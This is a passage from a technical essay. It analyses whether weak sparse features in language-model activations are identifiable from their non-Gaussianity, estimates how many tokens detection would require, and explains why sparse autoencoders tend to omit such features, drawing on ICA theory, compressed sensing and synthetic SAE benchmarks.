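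Some of the noise remains ambiguous. Suppose a source takes the values +1 and −1, with Gaussian noise along its direction. The same data could come from a source that fluctuates around +1 and −1, with no separate noise. To settle such cases, Forré calls a variable Gaussian-free if it can't be written as the sum of a Gaussian and another variable independent of it. Every variable splits into a Gaussian-free part and a Gaussian part, and the split is unique up to a constant shift.

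Any variable that is bounded, even on one side only, is Gaussian-free, because a sum that includes an independent Gaussian has no upper or lower bound. A sparse feature is also Gaussian-free, even if its amplitude is unbounded, because it is exactly zero on most tokens, and a sum that includes an independent Gaussian takes any single value with probability zero.

Forré proves that the data also determine the noise covariance and the distribution of each source when all the sources are Gaussian-free and there are no more sources than dimensions. That theorem doesn't extend to superposition, where there are more features than dimensions. The directions are still identifiable in that case, but the theory doesn't guarantee that we can tell how much of the Gaussian noise comes from the features' own amplitudes.

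### A sum of sparse features is never exactly Gaussian

The weak-feature argument effectively moves the weak features out of s and into E. This would be legitimate if their sum were exactly Gaussian, and only the sum's covariance would then be visible. But Cramér's decomposition theorem shows that independent, non-Gaussian features cannot have an exactly Gaussian sum, because if the sum of two independent variables is Gaussian, both variables are Gaussian. Lévy stated this result in 1935, as *Three remarkable properties of the Normal distribution* (2018) recounts, and Cramér proved it a year later.

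To apply the theorem, let the first variable be one weak feature's contribution along some direction, and let the second be everything else. A sparse feature's contribution isn't Gaussian, so the total can't be either. The central limit theorem doesn't contradict this, since it describes a limit that no layer reaches.

Even an infinite list of features, such as Elhage and colleagues imagined, would not make the sum exactly Gaussian. As long as the sum converges, we can still apply Cramér's theorem to one feature and the sum of the rest. The sum becomes exactly Gaussian only in a limit where every feature shrinks to zero.

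A theorem that Marcinkiewicz published in 1939 describes the trace that remains. In the version given by Goyal, Vempala and Xiao (2014), in *Fourier PCA and Robust Tensor Decomposition*, a variable with only finitely many nonzero cumulants must be Gaussian. A non-Gaussian sum whose cumulants all exist therefore has nonzero cumulants at infinitely many orders above two. (For heavy-tailed features such as the Lomax ones, cumulants may not exist, but Cramér's theorem still applies.)

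The theorem doesn't determine which higher cumulants are nonzero, so a method that uses only kurtosis can miss a feature. Forré gives the example of a variable that is +a on a sixth of tokens, −a on another sixth, and zero otherwise. Its third, fourth and fifth cumulants are zero, but its sixth is −(2/9)a⁶. Rare on/off features don't have this problem, because their fourth cumulants are positive when they are active on less than about 21% of tokens, and positive cumulants can't cancel when added up.

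Under these assumptions, a method based on non-Gaussianity can find all of the weak features if it has infinite data.

### Do real features meet the conditions?

The number of features is the easiest condition to check. The identifiability theorem allows any finite number, and the fourth cumulants alone may be enough to identify the feature directions. For activations with d dimensions, these cumulants form a d × d × d × d array. A result that Wang and Seigal use in one of their proofs implies that, apart from special arrangements, only one set of directions can produce such an array if there are fewer than about (d + 1)(d + 2)(d + 3)/24 directions. For d = 4,000, this limit is 2.67 billion, about twice Olah's 1.3 billion.

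Goyal and colleagues note that decomposing such an array to find the directions is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Their method gets around this by using two related arrays of higher order, and it tolerates Gaussian noise of unknown covariance. With arrays of order four, it can handle up to d(d + 1)/2 features, or about 8 million here. For 1.3 billion features it would need order six, and each feature would have to differ from a Gaussian in some cumulant of order seven or higher.

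The guarantee also requires a number of samples polynomial in mᵏ, where m is the number of features and k would be at least eight. For 1.3 billion features, mᵏ is more than 10⁷². This is an upper bound, and another algorithm might need fewer samples, but it shows that a proof of identifiability does not guarantee that the features can be recovered in practice.

Every theorem so far also assumes independence, which is much more doubtful because related features tend to appear together. In *Beyond independent component analysis*, Ribot, Seigal and Zwiernik (2025) work out how far this assumption can be relaxed when there are as many sources as dimensions. A can still be identified if knowing one source never changes the expected value of another, provided the sources are sufficiently varied. If this requirement is dropped for even one pair of sources, A generally cannot be identified from the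 cumulants of any single order.

The weaker condition allows some kinds of dependence. For instance, the magnitudes of two sources can rise and fall together if their signs are random and independent. But it doesn't help with on/off features. The expected value of such a feature is its amplitude times its frequency, so the condition requires that one feature's presence never change another's frequency, which for a pair of on/off features is the same as independence.

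Dependent features can even add up to an exact Gaussian. We can split a Gaussian variable with mean zero into its positive and negative parts and treat them as two features with opposite directions that are never active together. Each part is zero half the time and clearly non-Gaussian, but their sum is the original Gaussian. Doing the same on every axis of a Gaussian distribution with equal variance in all directions produces a set of such features. A rotated set of axes would produce the same distribution, so we could never tell from the data which set was real.

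This construction works only if the features' amplitudes precisely match the way they exclude one another, and nothing suggests that a trained network would arrange its features this way. Still, it shows that features can be hidden in principle if they are not independent. In most cases dependence probably has a milder effect, such as merging features that always appear together into one direction. Independent subspace analysis, which *Cumulant Tensors in Partitioned Independent Component Analysis* (2024) traces to Cardoso, is designed for intermediate cases. It assumes independence only between groups of sources and looks for the subspace each group occupies.

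The last condition is linearity. If the sources can combine in an arbitrary nonlinear way, their independence no longer determines them. Given two measurements with a continuous joint distribution, we can replace the first with its percentile, and the second with its percentile among data points that share the same first value. The two new numbers are independent whatever process generated the data, so finding independent coordinates doesn't show that they are the original sources.

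Features could depart from linearity in more limited ways. The curved features that Michaud and colleagues consider have no single direction to identify. Rescaling activation vectors to a common length before analysing them also breaks the additive model, because each feature's contribution then depends on which others are active.

### Nearly Gaussian sums

Cramér's theorem applies to sums that are exactly Gaussian, and its conclusion becomes much weaker when a sum is only close to Gaussian. Suppose the distribution function of a sum of two independent parts differs from a Gaussian one by at most ε. *Stability of Bernstein's Theorem and Soft Doubling for Vector Gaussian Channels* (2022) reports Sapogov's result that each part must then be within a constant times 1/√(−ln ε) of a Gaussian, and that no faster rate is possible in general.

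This rate is extremely slow. For ε = 10⁻⁶, the factor 1/√(−ln ε) is 0.27, and making the sum a million times closer to Gaussian reduces the factor only to 0.19. A sum can therefore be Gaussian to many decimal places while its parts are far from Gaussian, which is what the weak-feature argument requires.

Premise 3 is therefore reduced to a claim about limited resources. With a given number of tokens and amount of computation, methods that use only the distribution of activation vectors may be unable to find features below a certain strength. It doesn't cover methods that also use the network's responses to changes in its activations. The claim also depends on how fast the non-Gaussian trace fades relative to the growth in data. *Quantifying identifiability in independent component analysis*, by Sokol, Maathuis and Falkeborg, gives evidence that if the sources' departure from a Gaussian shrinks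 at least as fast as 1/√n, where n is the number of samples, the data again reveal only AAᵀ.

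## How much data would reveal one weak feature?

If a feature is active on one token in ten thousand and its amplitude equals the background spread, detecting it takes about 5 billion tokens, even for a researcher who already knows its direction. Halving the amplitude raises the number of tokens needed 64-fold, and having to search for the direction raises it much further.

### Along a known direction

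The easiest version of the problem is to take a feature's direction v as given and ask whether the readings v·x betray a feature there. Let the background along v be Gaussian with standard deviation τ, and let the feature add a on a fraction p of tokens. The background contributes nothing to the third and fourth cumulants, so these come entirely from the feature and are about pa³ and pa⁴. Dividing them by τ³ and τ⁴ gives

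skewness ≈ p(a/τ)³

excess kurtosis ≈ p(a/τ)⁴

provided that pa² is small compared with τ². Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is, and like excess kurtosis it is zero for a Gaussian.

A finite sample of pure Gaussian noise also has some skewness and kurtosis by chance. With n tokens, the standard error of the excess kurtosis is √(24/n), the value that Jin, Starck and colleagues (2005) use in *Cosmological non-Gaussian Signature Detection*. The standard error of the skewness is √(6/n). If we require the expected signal to be three standard errors, the number of tokens is

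n ≈ 54 / (p²(a/τ)⁶) for skewness

n ≈ 216 / (p²(a/τ)⁸) for kurtosis

The table gives the results for p = 0.0001.

| Amplitude (a/τ) | Tokens needed (skewness) | Tokens needed (kurtosis) | Active tokens in the smaller sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.4 × 10¹⁵ | 2.2 × 10¹⁸ | 540 billion |
| 0.5 | 3.5 × 10¹¹ | 5.5 × 10¹² | 35 million |
| 1 | 5.4 × 10⁹ | 2.2 × 10¹⁰ | 540,000 |
| 2 | 84 million | 84 million | 8,400 |
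| 5 | 350,000 | 55,000 | 6 |

At a = τ, the feature is active on 540,000 tokens of the smaller sample and is still only just detectable. The difficulty is that nothing marks those tokens out from the other 5.4 billion. (With labels for the active tokens, a researcher could simply compare averages and would need far fewer.)

For comparison, Gao and colleagues trained their largest SAE, which has 16 million latents, on 40 billion tokens of activations from GPT-4. That many tokens would be enough to detect a feature with p = 0.0001 and an amplitude of at least 0.72τ if its direction were known.

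The amplitude depends on how many features are active at once. If K equal features make up the whole background of a 4,000-dimensional layer, the earlier relation a/τ = √(d/K) gives a = τ only when K = 4,000. With K = 100, a is about 6τ, and some tens of thousands of tokens are enough to reveal a feature. That many are needed mainly so that the feature appears a few times.

Could a cleverer statistic do much better? For an on/off feature, the cumulant of order k contributes about

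n × p² × (a/τ)²ᵏ / k!

to the evidence, measured in squared standard errors. Skewness is the k = 3 term and kurtosis the k = 4 term. The first two terms are the shifts in mean and variance, which are larger but useless here, because we don't know what the mean and variance would have been without the feature. At a = τ, the terms from k = 3 upwards add up to 0.218 × np², of which skewness supplies 0.167 × np². The best possible combination would therefore need 4.1 billion tokens instead of 5.4 billion. At a = 0.1τ, skewness supplies more than 99% of the usable evidence, so there is almost nothing left for another statistic to find.

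Skewness helps only if the feature pushes readings in one direction. If its amplitude is equally likely to be +a or −a, the odd terms vanish. Detection then depends on kurtosis, which raises the requirement at a = τ to about 20 billion tokens.

All these figures are optimistic because they assume an exactly Gaussian background. At a = τ the feature's excess kurtosis is 0.0001, whereas the sum of weak features has an excess kurtosis of about 0.03 along a random direction when K = 100. Comparing v with other directions would help only if the background's kurtosis were the same in all of them to within 0.0001. Tokens from the same passage also aren't independent, so a billion tokens of text contain less information than a billion independent samples.

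### Strong features produce outliers

A rare feature can be easy to detect if it is strong. The first section compared two features with equal variance. A few million tokens are enough to detect the strong one (10τ on one token in a million), because Gaussian noise practically never produces a reading of 10τ, so a couple of such readings are conclusive. Detecting the weak one (0.1τ on one token in a hundred) with the skewness test takes about 540 billion tokens, even though it is active on more than 5 billion of them.

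The same contrast appears when p is fixed at 0.0001. With a = 5τ, the feature is active on about ten tokens in a sample of 100,000, and about five of those have readings above 5τ. Gaussian noise alone would produce an average of only 0.03 such readings in a sample of that size. With a = τ, there are no such outliers to inspect, and even among tokens with readings above 4τ, only about one in 235 has the feature.

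For features of intermediate strength, counting readings in the tail can work better than calculating moments. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) analyses this case. The n observations come from Gaussians with standard deviation one, and a small fraction have mean μ while the rest have mean zero. In our problem the observations are tokens, the fraction is p, and μ is a/τ.

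To describe what is detectable as n grows, they write the fraction as n^(−β) and the mean as √(2r ln n). Earlier work by Ingster implies a sharp boundary:

r > β − 1/2, if β is between 1/2 and 3/4

r > (1 − √(1 − β))², if β is between 3/4 and 1

Above the boundary, a test designed for the exact values of p and μ becomes fully reliable as n grows, while every test fails below it.

Donoho and Jin's test doesn't require these values. At each threshold, it compares the number of observations above the threshold with the number expected from a Gaussian and divides the difference by its standard deviation. The test statistic is the largest result over all thresholds, and the test succeeds everywhere above the boundary. They call it higher criticism, after the statistician John Tukey's story about a young psychologist who ran 250 tests and was proud that 11 were significant at the 5% level, although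 chance alone would produce 12.5 on average.

One of Donoho and Jin's simulations uses a million observations, of which 1,000 have a mean μ of about 2.04. The excess kurtosis is about 3.5 standard errors from zero. Counting observations above μ does slightly worse, because the shifted observations add about 480 to the 20,900 expected by chance, an excess of 3.3 standard errors. Above 2μ, the shifted observations add about 21 to the 23 expected by chance, an excess of more than four standard errors. The excess is larger there because the number of Gaussian observations falls faster than the number of shifted ones as the threshold rises. Donoho and Jin show that 2μ is the best threshold whenever r is below 1/4.

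Tail counts don't help detect features with a = τ or less. Jin and colleagues note that simple moments are enough when β is below 1/2, which for p = 0.0001 means more than 10⁸ tokens. With fewer tokens, no statistic can detect a feature with a = τ, because its total usable evidence is less than half a standard error. Tail counts help only with features a few times stronger than the background. At a = 3τ, for example, counting readings above 4τ takes about 1.1 million tokens, while kurtosis takes 3.3 million.

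Tail counts also depend heavily on the background distribution. *Distribution-Free Tests for Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (2013) points out that higher criticism assumes this distribution is known. A background with an excess kurtosis of 0.03 would have about 27% more readings above 4τ than a Gaussian, while the feature with a = 3τ adds 50%. A researcher who assumed a Gaussian background could easily mistake the extra background readings for a feature.

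A feature is easier to detect if its amplitude has heavy tails, because it may be strong on a few tokens even if it is weak on average. Jin and colleagues studied a similar problem in astronomy, detecting faint traces of cosmic strings (hypothetical defects left over from the early universe) in almost Gaussian background radiation. In theory, if the non-Gaussian part has a finite eighth moment, kurtosis is the best detector, and if it has heavier, power-law tails, the largest single observation is better. The simulated strings appeared to have such power-law tails, but kurtosis still performed slightly better in a test on about 60,000 measurements. The strings' own excess kurtosis in that sample was 27, large enough to outweigh the theoretical disadvantage.

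### When the non-Gaussian part shrinks as data grows

Both formulas for n contain 1/p², so if a feature becomes rarer faster than 1/√n, its signal shrinks faster than the sampling error. Sokol and colleagues find the same threshold for recovering a whole mixing matrix. Their model has as many identically distributed sources as dimensions, and each source is drawn from a Gaussian with probability 1 − c and from some other fixed distribution with probability c. Readings along our feature's direction have nearly this form, with c = p, because they come from a Gaussian centred on zero for most tokens and from one centred on a for the rest.

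Sokol and colleagues let c fall as the number of samples n rises. They compare the data with the distributions that the true mixing matrix A and a different matrix B would produce. They choose B so that BBᵀ = AAᵀ, which would make the two distributions identical if the sources were Gaussian. With the actual sources, the distributions differ by an amount proportional to c, and the random error in the observed distribution is of order 1/√n. If c falls faster than 1/√n, the data end up as close to the distribution for B as to the one for A. If c falls more slowly, as n^(−ρ) with ρ below 1/2, the data end up closer to the distribution for A, under a technical condition on the two matrices.

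Simulations also tested two sources that were mostly Gaussian with a small exponential part, using up to 50,000 samples. With ρ = 0.25, the two matrices were clearly distinguishable. For ρ between 0.3 and 0.5, the separation was less clear, probably because the sample size needed to see the effect grows exponentially as ρ approaches 1/2.

For p = 0.0001, the threshold c = 1/√n corresponds to 10⁸ tokens. The factors of 54 and 216 and the powers of a/τ in our formulas determine how many more tokens a particular test needs. Sokol and colleagues keep the non-Gaussian distribution fixed, so their result applies to features that become rarer but not to features that become weaker.

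Sokol and colleagues say their result suggests that A can't be recovered, but they don't prove it. They measure the distance between distributions only by the largest difference between their distribution functions. The sum over cumulants supports the same conclusion, since the total evidence from all orders is proportional to np². But their model has a fixed number of dimensions and no superposition. They leave open what happens when the number of dimensions grows, when the sources have different distributions, or when a practical algorithm must find the matrix from a finite sample.

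### Searching for an unknown direction

A researcher who doesn't know the feature's direction faces two further problems. The first is statistical, because some of the many candidate directions will look non-Gaussian by chance. Auddy and Yuan (2023), in *Large Dimensional Independent Component Analysis*, use the fact that every direction in d dimensions is close to one in a set of at most 9ᵈ directions. With d = 4,000, the largest chance result among that many directions could be around √(2d ln 9), or 133 standard errors. Raising the threshold from 3 to 133 standard errors multiplies the number of tokens needed by about 2,000. For the feature with p = 0.0001 and a = τ, the skewness test would then need roughly 10¹³ tokens.

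The second problem is computational, since nobody can check 9⁴⁰⁰⁰ directions. Practical algorithms start from a random direction and improve it step by step. FastICA, the most popular ICA algorithm, does this by making the data's projection onto that direction less Gaussian.

Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025), in *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, measured how much data FastICA needs to find a single hidden direction. They generated d-dimensional data that were Gaussian in every direction except one, where they added a random value of +1 or −1, scaled to a fixed strength. They then whitened the data so the covariance could not be used to find the hidden direction. With n = d² samples per step, the overlap between FastICA's estimate and the true direction stayed near 1/√d, the typical value for a random guess. With slightly more than d³ samples per step, the estimate improved slowly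 and erratically. With d⁴, FastICA found the direction within a few steps. Ricci and colleagues also proved that these exponents hold for a single large step of the algorithm.

A rough calculation shows where d⁴ comes from. A random starting direction w has an overlap α of about 1/√d with the hidden direction. The kurtosis along w is proportional to α⁴, so its slope, which guides the algorithm, is proportional to α³, or d^(−3/2) at the start. Sampling errors in d coordinates add up to a random push of about √(d/n). The slope exceeds this push only if n is greater than d⁴.

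Other algorithms need less data. Ricci and colleagues show that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method for training neural networks, needs about d³ samples when it uses each sample once. They reduce this to about d² by averaging the objective over a wide range of directions around the current one, which makes the flat region less flat. This works only if the measure of non-Gaussianity suits the data. Kurtosis suits their data, but FastICA's usual measures do not.

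For d = 4,000, ignoring constant factors, these requirements are as follows.

| Method | Scaling | Samples at d = 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | d | 4,000 |
| Best known efficient methods | d² | 16 million |
| SGD, each sample used once | d³ | 64 billion |
| FastICA | d⁴ | 256 trillion |

Gao and colleagues used 40 billion tokens, which is 2,500 times the efficient limit and slightly fewer than SGD needs. FastICA would need 6,400 times as many as they used. SAEs are also trained by gradient descent, but on a different objective and with many directions at once, so the SGD figure doesn't predict how many tokens an SAE needs.

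Real data can also be easier than this model. When Ricci and colleagues ran FastICA on small patches of photographs, it failed with 2d samples but succeeded with 2d². They attribute the success to the strong non-Gaussianity of images, which a weak feature lacks. FastICA's usual measures of non-Gaussianity also treat positive and negative values alike, and Ricci and colleagues confirmed that it finds nothing when a hidden direction has skewness but no excess kurtosis. FastICA would therefore miss nearly all the evidence for a weak on/off feature, because that evidence is in the skewness.

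Lower bounds suggest that efficient methods need more samples than exhaustive search. For ICA with as many sources as dimensions, where every source has a kurtosis clearly different from zero, Auddy and Yuan prove that no method can reduce the error in the directions below the order of √(d/n), and that an extremely slow method achieves this rate. Maximizing the sample kurtosis fails when there are far fewer than d² samples, even if one finds the exact maximum. So does every estimator that is a low-degree polynomial in the data, a class that includes close approximations of many efficient algorithms. Diakonikolas, Karmalkar and colleagues (2024), in *Sum-of-Squares Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis*, prove a similar gap for sum-of-squares algorithms, another powerful family, when there is one hidden direction. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2025), in *PTF Testing Lower Bounds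 for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis*, study tests that compare a polynomial with any threshold. If the first m moments along the hidden direction match a Gaussian's, these tests need roughly d^(m/4) samples unless the polynomial's degree grows as a power of d. They also found a case where such a test succeeds with about that many samples, although the bounds for low-degree polynomials had suggested about d^(m/2). These results rule out particular classes of algorithms but don't prove that every efficient algorithm must fail.

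Vempala and Xiao (2014) state in *Max vs Min* that their algorithm runs in polynomial time and needs a number of samples nearly proportional to d, which seems to beat the d² limit. The algorithm isn't a low-degree polynomial of the data, so it doesn't formally contradict Auddy and Yuan's bound, but the claim is hard to reconcile with the general view that efficient methods need d² samples. Even if the claim is right, the algorithm would not help with weak features, because its sample requirement includes a factor of 1/Δ⁶, where Δ is the smallest excess kurtosis of any source. For Δ = 0.0001, this factor is 10²⁴.

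Most of these bounds assume a signal of fixed strength. *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs in Tensor PCA and Related Problems via Communication Complexity*, by Dudeja and Hsu (2024), describes how the amount of data needed depends on signal strength in a related problem, tensor PCA. In tensor PCA, each of n observations is a k-index array containing a hidden direction of strength λ plus Gaussian noise. Recovery is possible in principle once nλ² exceeds about d, but all known efficient methods need nλ² of at least about d^(k/2).

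We can apply the same scaling to a weak feature, whose skewness corresponds to k = 3 and λ = p(a/τ)³. The results are rough because constant factors are unknown and tensor PCA is only an analogy. For p = 0.0001 and a = τ, an efficient method would need about 2.5 × 10¹³ tokens, or 600 times as many as Gao and colleagues used. For a = 5τ, it would need 1.6 billion. With 40 billion tokens, an efficient method could find features with amplitudes down to about 3τ, compared with 0.72τ when the direction is known. A feature between these two amplitudes would have a measurable effect on the data, but a researcher could confirm it only after learning its direction in some other way.

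## Why would a sparse autoencoder leave weak features out?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) minimizes squared error using a few active latents, and its objective doesn't measure whether a direction is non-Gaussian. Reconstructing a weak feature removes very little error, and the SAE can usually remove more by using the same active latent to fit background noise. It would therefore fail to reconstruct most occurrences of a weak feature even if its dictionary contained the feature's exact direction. In tests on synthetic data with known features, SAEs missed most of the features, but few of those features were weak, so rarity and training explain most of the failures.

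### How much error a latent can remove

Suppose a latent has a feature's exact direction and fires exactly when the feature is active. It then removes a² from the squared error on a fraction p of tokens, which reduces the average squared error by pa². For the weak feature from the first section (amplitude 0.1 on one token in a hundred, with a background spread of 1), this reduction is one part in 40 million of the total variance of a 4,000-dimensional layer.

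Representing the strong, rare feature from the same comparison (amplitude 10 on one token in a million) reduces the average squared error by the same amount, but requires an active latent far less often. Each activation removes 100 units of squared error, whereas the weak feature requires an active latent on one token in a hundred and removes only 0.01 units each time.

An SAE has a limited width and a limited L0. If width is the constraint, the best features to include are those with the largest pa², where p is the probability that a feature is active and a is its magnitude when active, so rarity and weakness both make a feature less worth including. If L0 is the constraint, each active latent reduces the squared error by a², so a feature's value depends on its strength and not on how rare it is.

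### Competition for the active latents

On each token, the latents of a TopK SAE compete for k places. Background noise gives every latent a reading with a standard deviation of about τ, even when its feature is absent. The chance that such a reading exceeds tτ falls roughly as exp(−t²/2), so we can expect about one of m latents to exceed tτ when exp(−t²/2) = 1/m. The largest false reading is therefore about

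τ√(2 ln m)

For a million latents, this formula gives 5.3τ, and the exact average is 4.9τ.

A feature's latent only has to be among the k largest, which is somewhat easier. If background noise filled all k = 60 places, the cutoff would be about 3.85τ in an SAE with a million latents and 2.7τ in one with 16,000. Strong features raise the cutoff by occupying places. If they take 50 of the 60 in the million-latent SAE, the cutoff for the other ten is 4.3τ.

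The table shows what a cutoff of 3.85τ does to a feature with p = 0.0001 whose direction is already in the dictionary.

| Amplitude (a/τ) | Share of the feature's appearances on which its latent fires | Share of the latent's firings that contain the feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.009% | 0.015% |
| 0.5 | 0.04% | 0.07% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 3% | 5% |
| 3 | 20% | 25% |
| 5 | 88% | 59% |

At a = τ, the latent misses the feature about 450 times for each time it detects it, and more than 99% of its firings are false. Raising the latent's bias would make it fire more often, but the reconstruction would get worse. Firing on a false reading above the cutoff removes at least 14.8τ² of squared error, while firing every time the feature is present would remove only 2τ² on average, half of it from noise along the same direction.

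The latent would probably not keep the feature's direction for long either. In a TopK SAE, the reconstruction error adjusts a latent only on tokens where it is active. If nearly all of those tokens contain only background noise, the feature has almost no influence on the latent's direction.

More data would not make an SAE include weak features. A statistical test for a weak feature can pool evidence from billions of tokens, but an SAE selects latents separately for each token, with a cutoff that depends only on m and k. A million-latent SAE with k = 60 would almost never use a latent for a feature at 0.72τ, even though 40 billion tokens are enough to detect one with p = 0.0001 along a known direction.

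### Many small contributions, few active latents

A limit on active latents also restricts how much of the weak features' sum an SAE can reconstruct. Suppose this sum is a Gaussian vector with equal variance in all d directions, and the dictionary consists of d perpendicular latents. The best k latents for a token are the ones with the k largest squared readings. By the same reasoning as for the largest false reading, the k-th largest square is about 2 ln(d/k) times the variance. The chosen latents therefore hold roughly this share of the vector's squared length:

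(2k/d) × ln(d/k)

For d = 4,000 and k = 60, the formula gives 12.6% of the squared length, and the exact figure is 11.6%. Capturing half would take about 500 active latents, and capturing 90% would take about 1,800. A much larger dictionary doesn't help much, since 60 latents chosen from a million random directions could capture about a fifth.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, prove an upper bound of the same kind. They model a language model's activations on reasoning text as the sum of two parts. One is a fixed cue, such as the direction for the word "wait", with amplitude a. The other is a Gaussian vector spread equally over D directions, which represents everything that varies between one piece of reasoning and another. They give the SAE a perfect dictionary, with one perpendicular latent for each direction.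 With k active latents, the SAE then recovers on average at most this share of the Gaussian part:

(k/D) × (2 ln(2D) + 2)

For D = 4,000 and k = 60, the bound is 30%. This is well above the exact 11.6% because the proof bounds each selected coordinate by the largest one. For a fixed k, the bound still shrinks towards zero as D grows.

The SAE is much more likely to keep the cue. Ma and colleagues show that it omits a cue of amplitude a with probability at most 2D × exp(−a²/2σ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the Gaussian part in one direction. For D = 4,000, this bound is about 1% when a = 5.2σ. At that amplitude, the cue supplies less than 1% of the total squared length, yet the SAE almost always keeps it and discards most of the rest.

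SAEs that penalize the total size of activations instead of their number behave similarly. If the penalty is λ per unit of activation, the best response in this model is to reduce each reading by λ/2 and set readings smaller than λ/2 to zero. With λ/2 = 3σ, the SAE recovers less than 0.3% of the Gaussian part, while the cue loses only 3σ of its amplitude.

Ma and colleagues chose a Gaussian because it is easy to analyse, and they didn't derive it from a sum of weak features. Their theorem also doesn't cover training, because it assumes the SAE starts with the right dictionary. But it shows that if the sum of weak features is nearly Gaussian (premise 2), sparsity alone is enough to make SAEs miss those features (premise 4).

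A small k can exclude strong features as well. In the earlier example with K = 100, each feature's amplitude of 6.3τ is well above the cutoff, but an SAE with k = 60 must still omit at least 40 of them on a typical token. A larger k would fix this.

### Small coefficients as noise in compressed sensing

Treating small contributions as noise is an established idea in compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing about recovering a long list of mostly zero coefficients from far fewer measurements. An SAE's encoder has a similar task, with feature amplitudes as the coefficients and the d numbers in x as the measurements. Compressed sensing assumes the directions are known, so its results describe a best case for the encoder.

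Candes, Romberg and Tao (2005), in *Stable Signal Recovery from Incomplete and Inaccurate Measurements*, analyse a method that considers every list of coefficients consistent with the measurements, up to a noise level ε, and picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. If only S coefficients are nonzero and the directions overlap little enough, the error is at most a constant times ε. If there are smaller coefficients besides the S largest, the bound gains a second term:

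error ≤ C₁ × ε + C₂ × (sum of the absolute values of the smaller coefficients) / √S

For well-behaved directions, C₁ is about 12 and C₂ is about 8.8. The smaller coefficients act as extra noise in the bound, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that they can be recovered individually. Suppose S is 60 and there are also 100 active weak features, each with amplitude a. The second term is then about 113a, although the weak features' sum has a length of only about 10a. The bound is high because it must cover the worst possible arrangement of small coefficients.

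Noise folding, which occurs when noise affects the coefficients before measurement, is a closer match to the weak-feature argument. In *Noise Folding in Compressed Sensing*, Arias-Castro and Eldar (2011) suppose that every coefficient, including those that should be zero, carries independent noise with variance σ₀². Each of the d measurements then combines noise from all N coefficients. They show that this is equivalent to an ordinary compressed sensing problem with slightly different directions and a noise variance of (N/d) × σ₀² in each measurement. For a million features in 4,000 dimensions, N/d is 250.

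If we treat each weak feature as the noise on its own coefficient, then σ₀² is about pa², and the folded variance is Npa²/d = Ka²/d. This is the same formula for τ² that we calculated earlier for the background spread. For the equivalence to hold, the noise must be uncorrelated across coefficients and have the same variance in each, but it doesn't have to be Gaussian.

*The Pros and Cons of Compressive Sensing for Wideband Signal Acquisition* (2011), which concerns radio receivers, extends noise folding to signals with no noise. Many real signals have a few large coefficients and a long tail of small ones, and the tail can often be modelled as uncorrelated noise. With ordinary noise folding, halving the number of measurements doubles the noise power. The increase is larger with "tail-folding", because a method with fewer measurements can recover fewer of the large coefficients, and the rest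 become part of the tail.

These results support only part of the weak-feature argument. They show that small coefficients interfere with recovering large ones from a single set of measurements. But compressed sensing assumes the directions are already known, so the results don't show that the small coefficients' directions can't be learned from many tokens.

### When theory says an SAE will succeed

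Two theoretical results identify conditions under which SAEs recover the true features, and a large number of weak features violates both. The first comes from *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which studies an SAE without biases whose encoder and decoder use the same directions, and shows that features that are active together can shrink or vanish. If two features point in opposite directions and have amplitudes 1.0 and 0.8, the activations contain only the difference, so the SAE outputs 0.2 for the first feature and 0 for the second. Three features spaced 120 degrees apart in a plane, with amplitudes 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, come out as 0.3, 0 and 0. The features in these examples shrink or vanish because they interfere with one another, even though none is especially weak.

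Cui and colleagues prove full recovery in the limit of extreme sparsity, where two features are almost never active at once. In the weak-feature argument, by contrast, hundreds or thousands are active on every token. The theorem also requires at least as many latents as features, and no two features may have a positive overlap. A d-dimensional layer can hold at most 2d directions without positive overlaps, or 8,000 when d is 4,000.

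The second result is the theorem by Peng and colleagues that larger SAEs recover more features, starting with the most common. It guarantees that an SAE with m latents recovers a feature of frequency p if

p ≥ C × T(m)

where T(m) is the total frequency of all features beyond the m most common and C is an unspecified constant. T(m) is the co-active count of the features that don't fit in the dictionary. If 100 of them are active on a typical token, the condition becomes p ≥ 100C. No frequency exceeds 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing unless C is below 0.01.

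In simulations, Peng and colleagues recovered many more features than the theorem guarantees, so the theorem's condition is probably stricter than necessary. The theorem also assumes that all features have amplitudes in the same range, so the failure it describes happens because features are rare rather than weak.

### Tests on data with known features

Researchers can generate synthetic data from features they choose and check which ones an SAE finds. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses 100-dimensional data generated from 3,200 features with random directions, about 20 of which are active at a time. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, matching the data.

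Korznikov and colleagues compared four types of SAE on two versions of the data. BatchTopK applies TopK's limit on active latents to a whole batch instead of to each sample. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. Matryoshka SAEs train nested dictionaries, so the first few latents must give a usable reconstruction alone. Every feature had the same frequency in one version of the data, while in the other the frequencies ranged from about one sample in 16 to three in a million.

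| SAE type | Features recovered, equal frequencies | Features recovered, unequal frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% (about 1,380) |
| BatchTopK | 3 of 3,200 | 7–9% (about 220–290) |
| JumpReLU | almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

These failures were hard to detect from reconstruction quality. The three unsuccessful types explained about 67% of the variance when frequencies were equal, and all four types explained about 71% when frequencies were unequal.

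When features were equally frequent, the failures must have come from the SAE design or its training, because TopK recovered nearly all the features from the same kind of data. Korznikov and colleagues attribute its success to the strict limit on how many latents can be active in each sample, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. When frequencies were unequal, the SAEs found almost only the most common features. All features had the same amplitude distribution, so the missing ones were rarer but no weaker than the others.

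The test provides some evidence about feature strength. With d = 100 and K = 20, each feature's amplitude is about √(100/20) = 2.2 times the background spread τ. With noise alone, a latent would need to reach about 2.5τ to rank in the top 20 of 3,200, so TopK learned features slightly below this cutoff. The cutoff is therefore gradual, and an SAE can learn a frequent feature even if it detects that feature only some of the times it appears.

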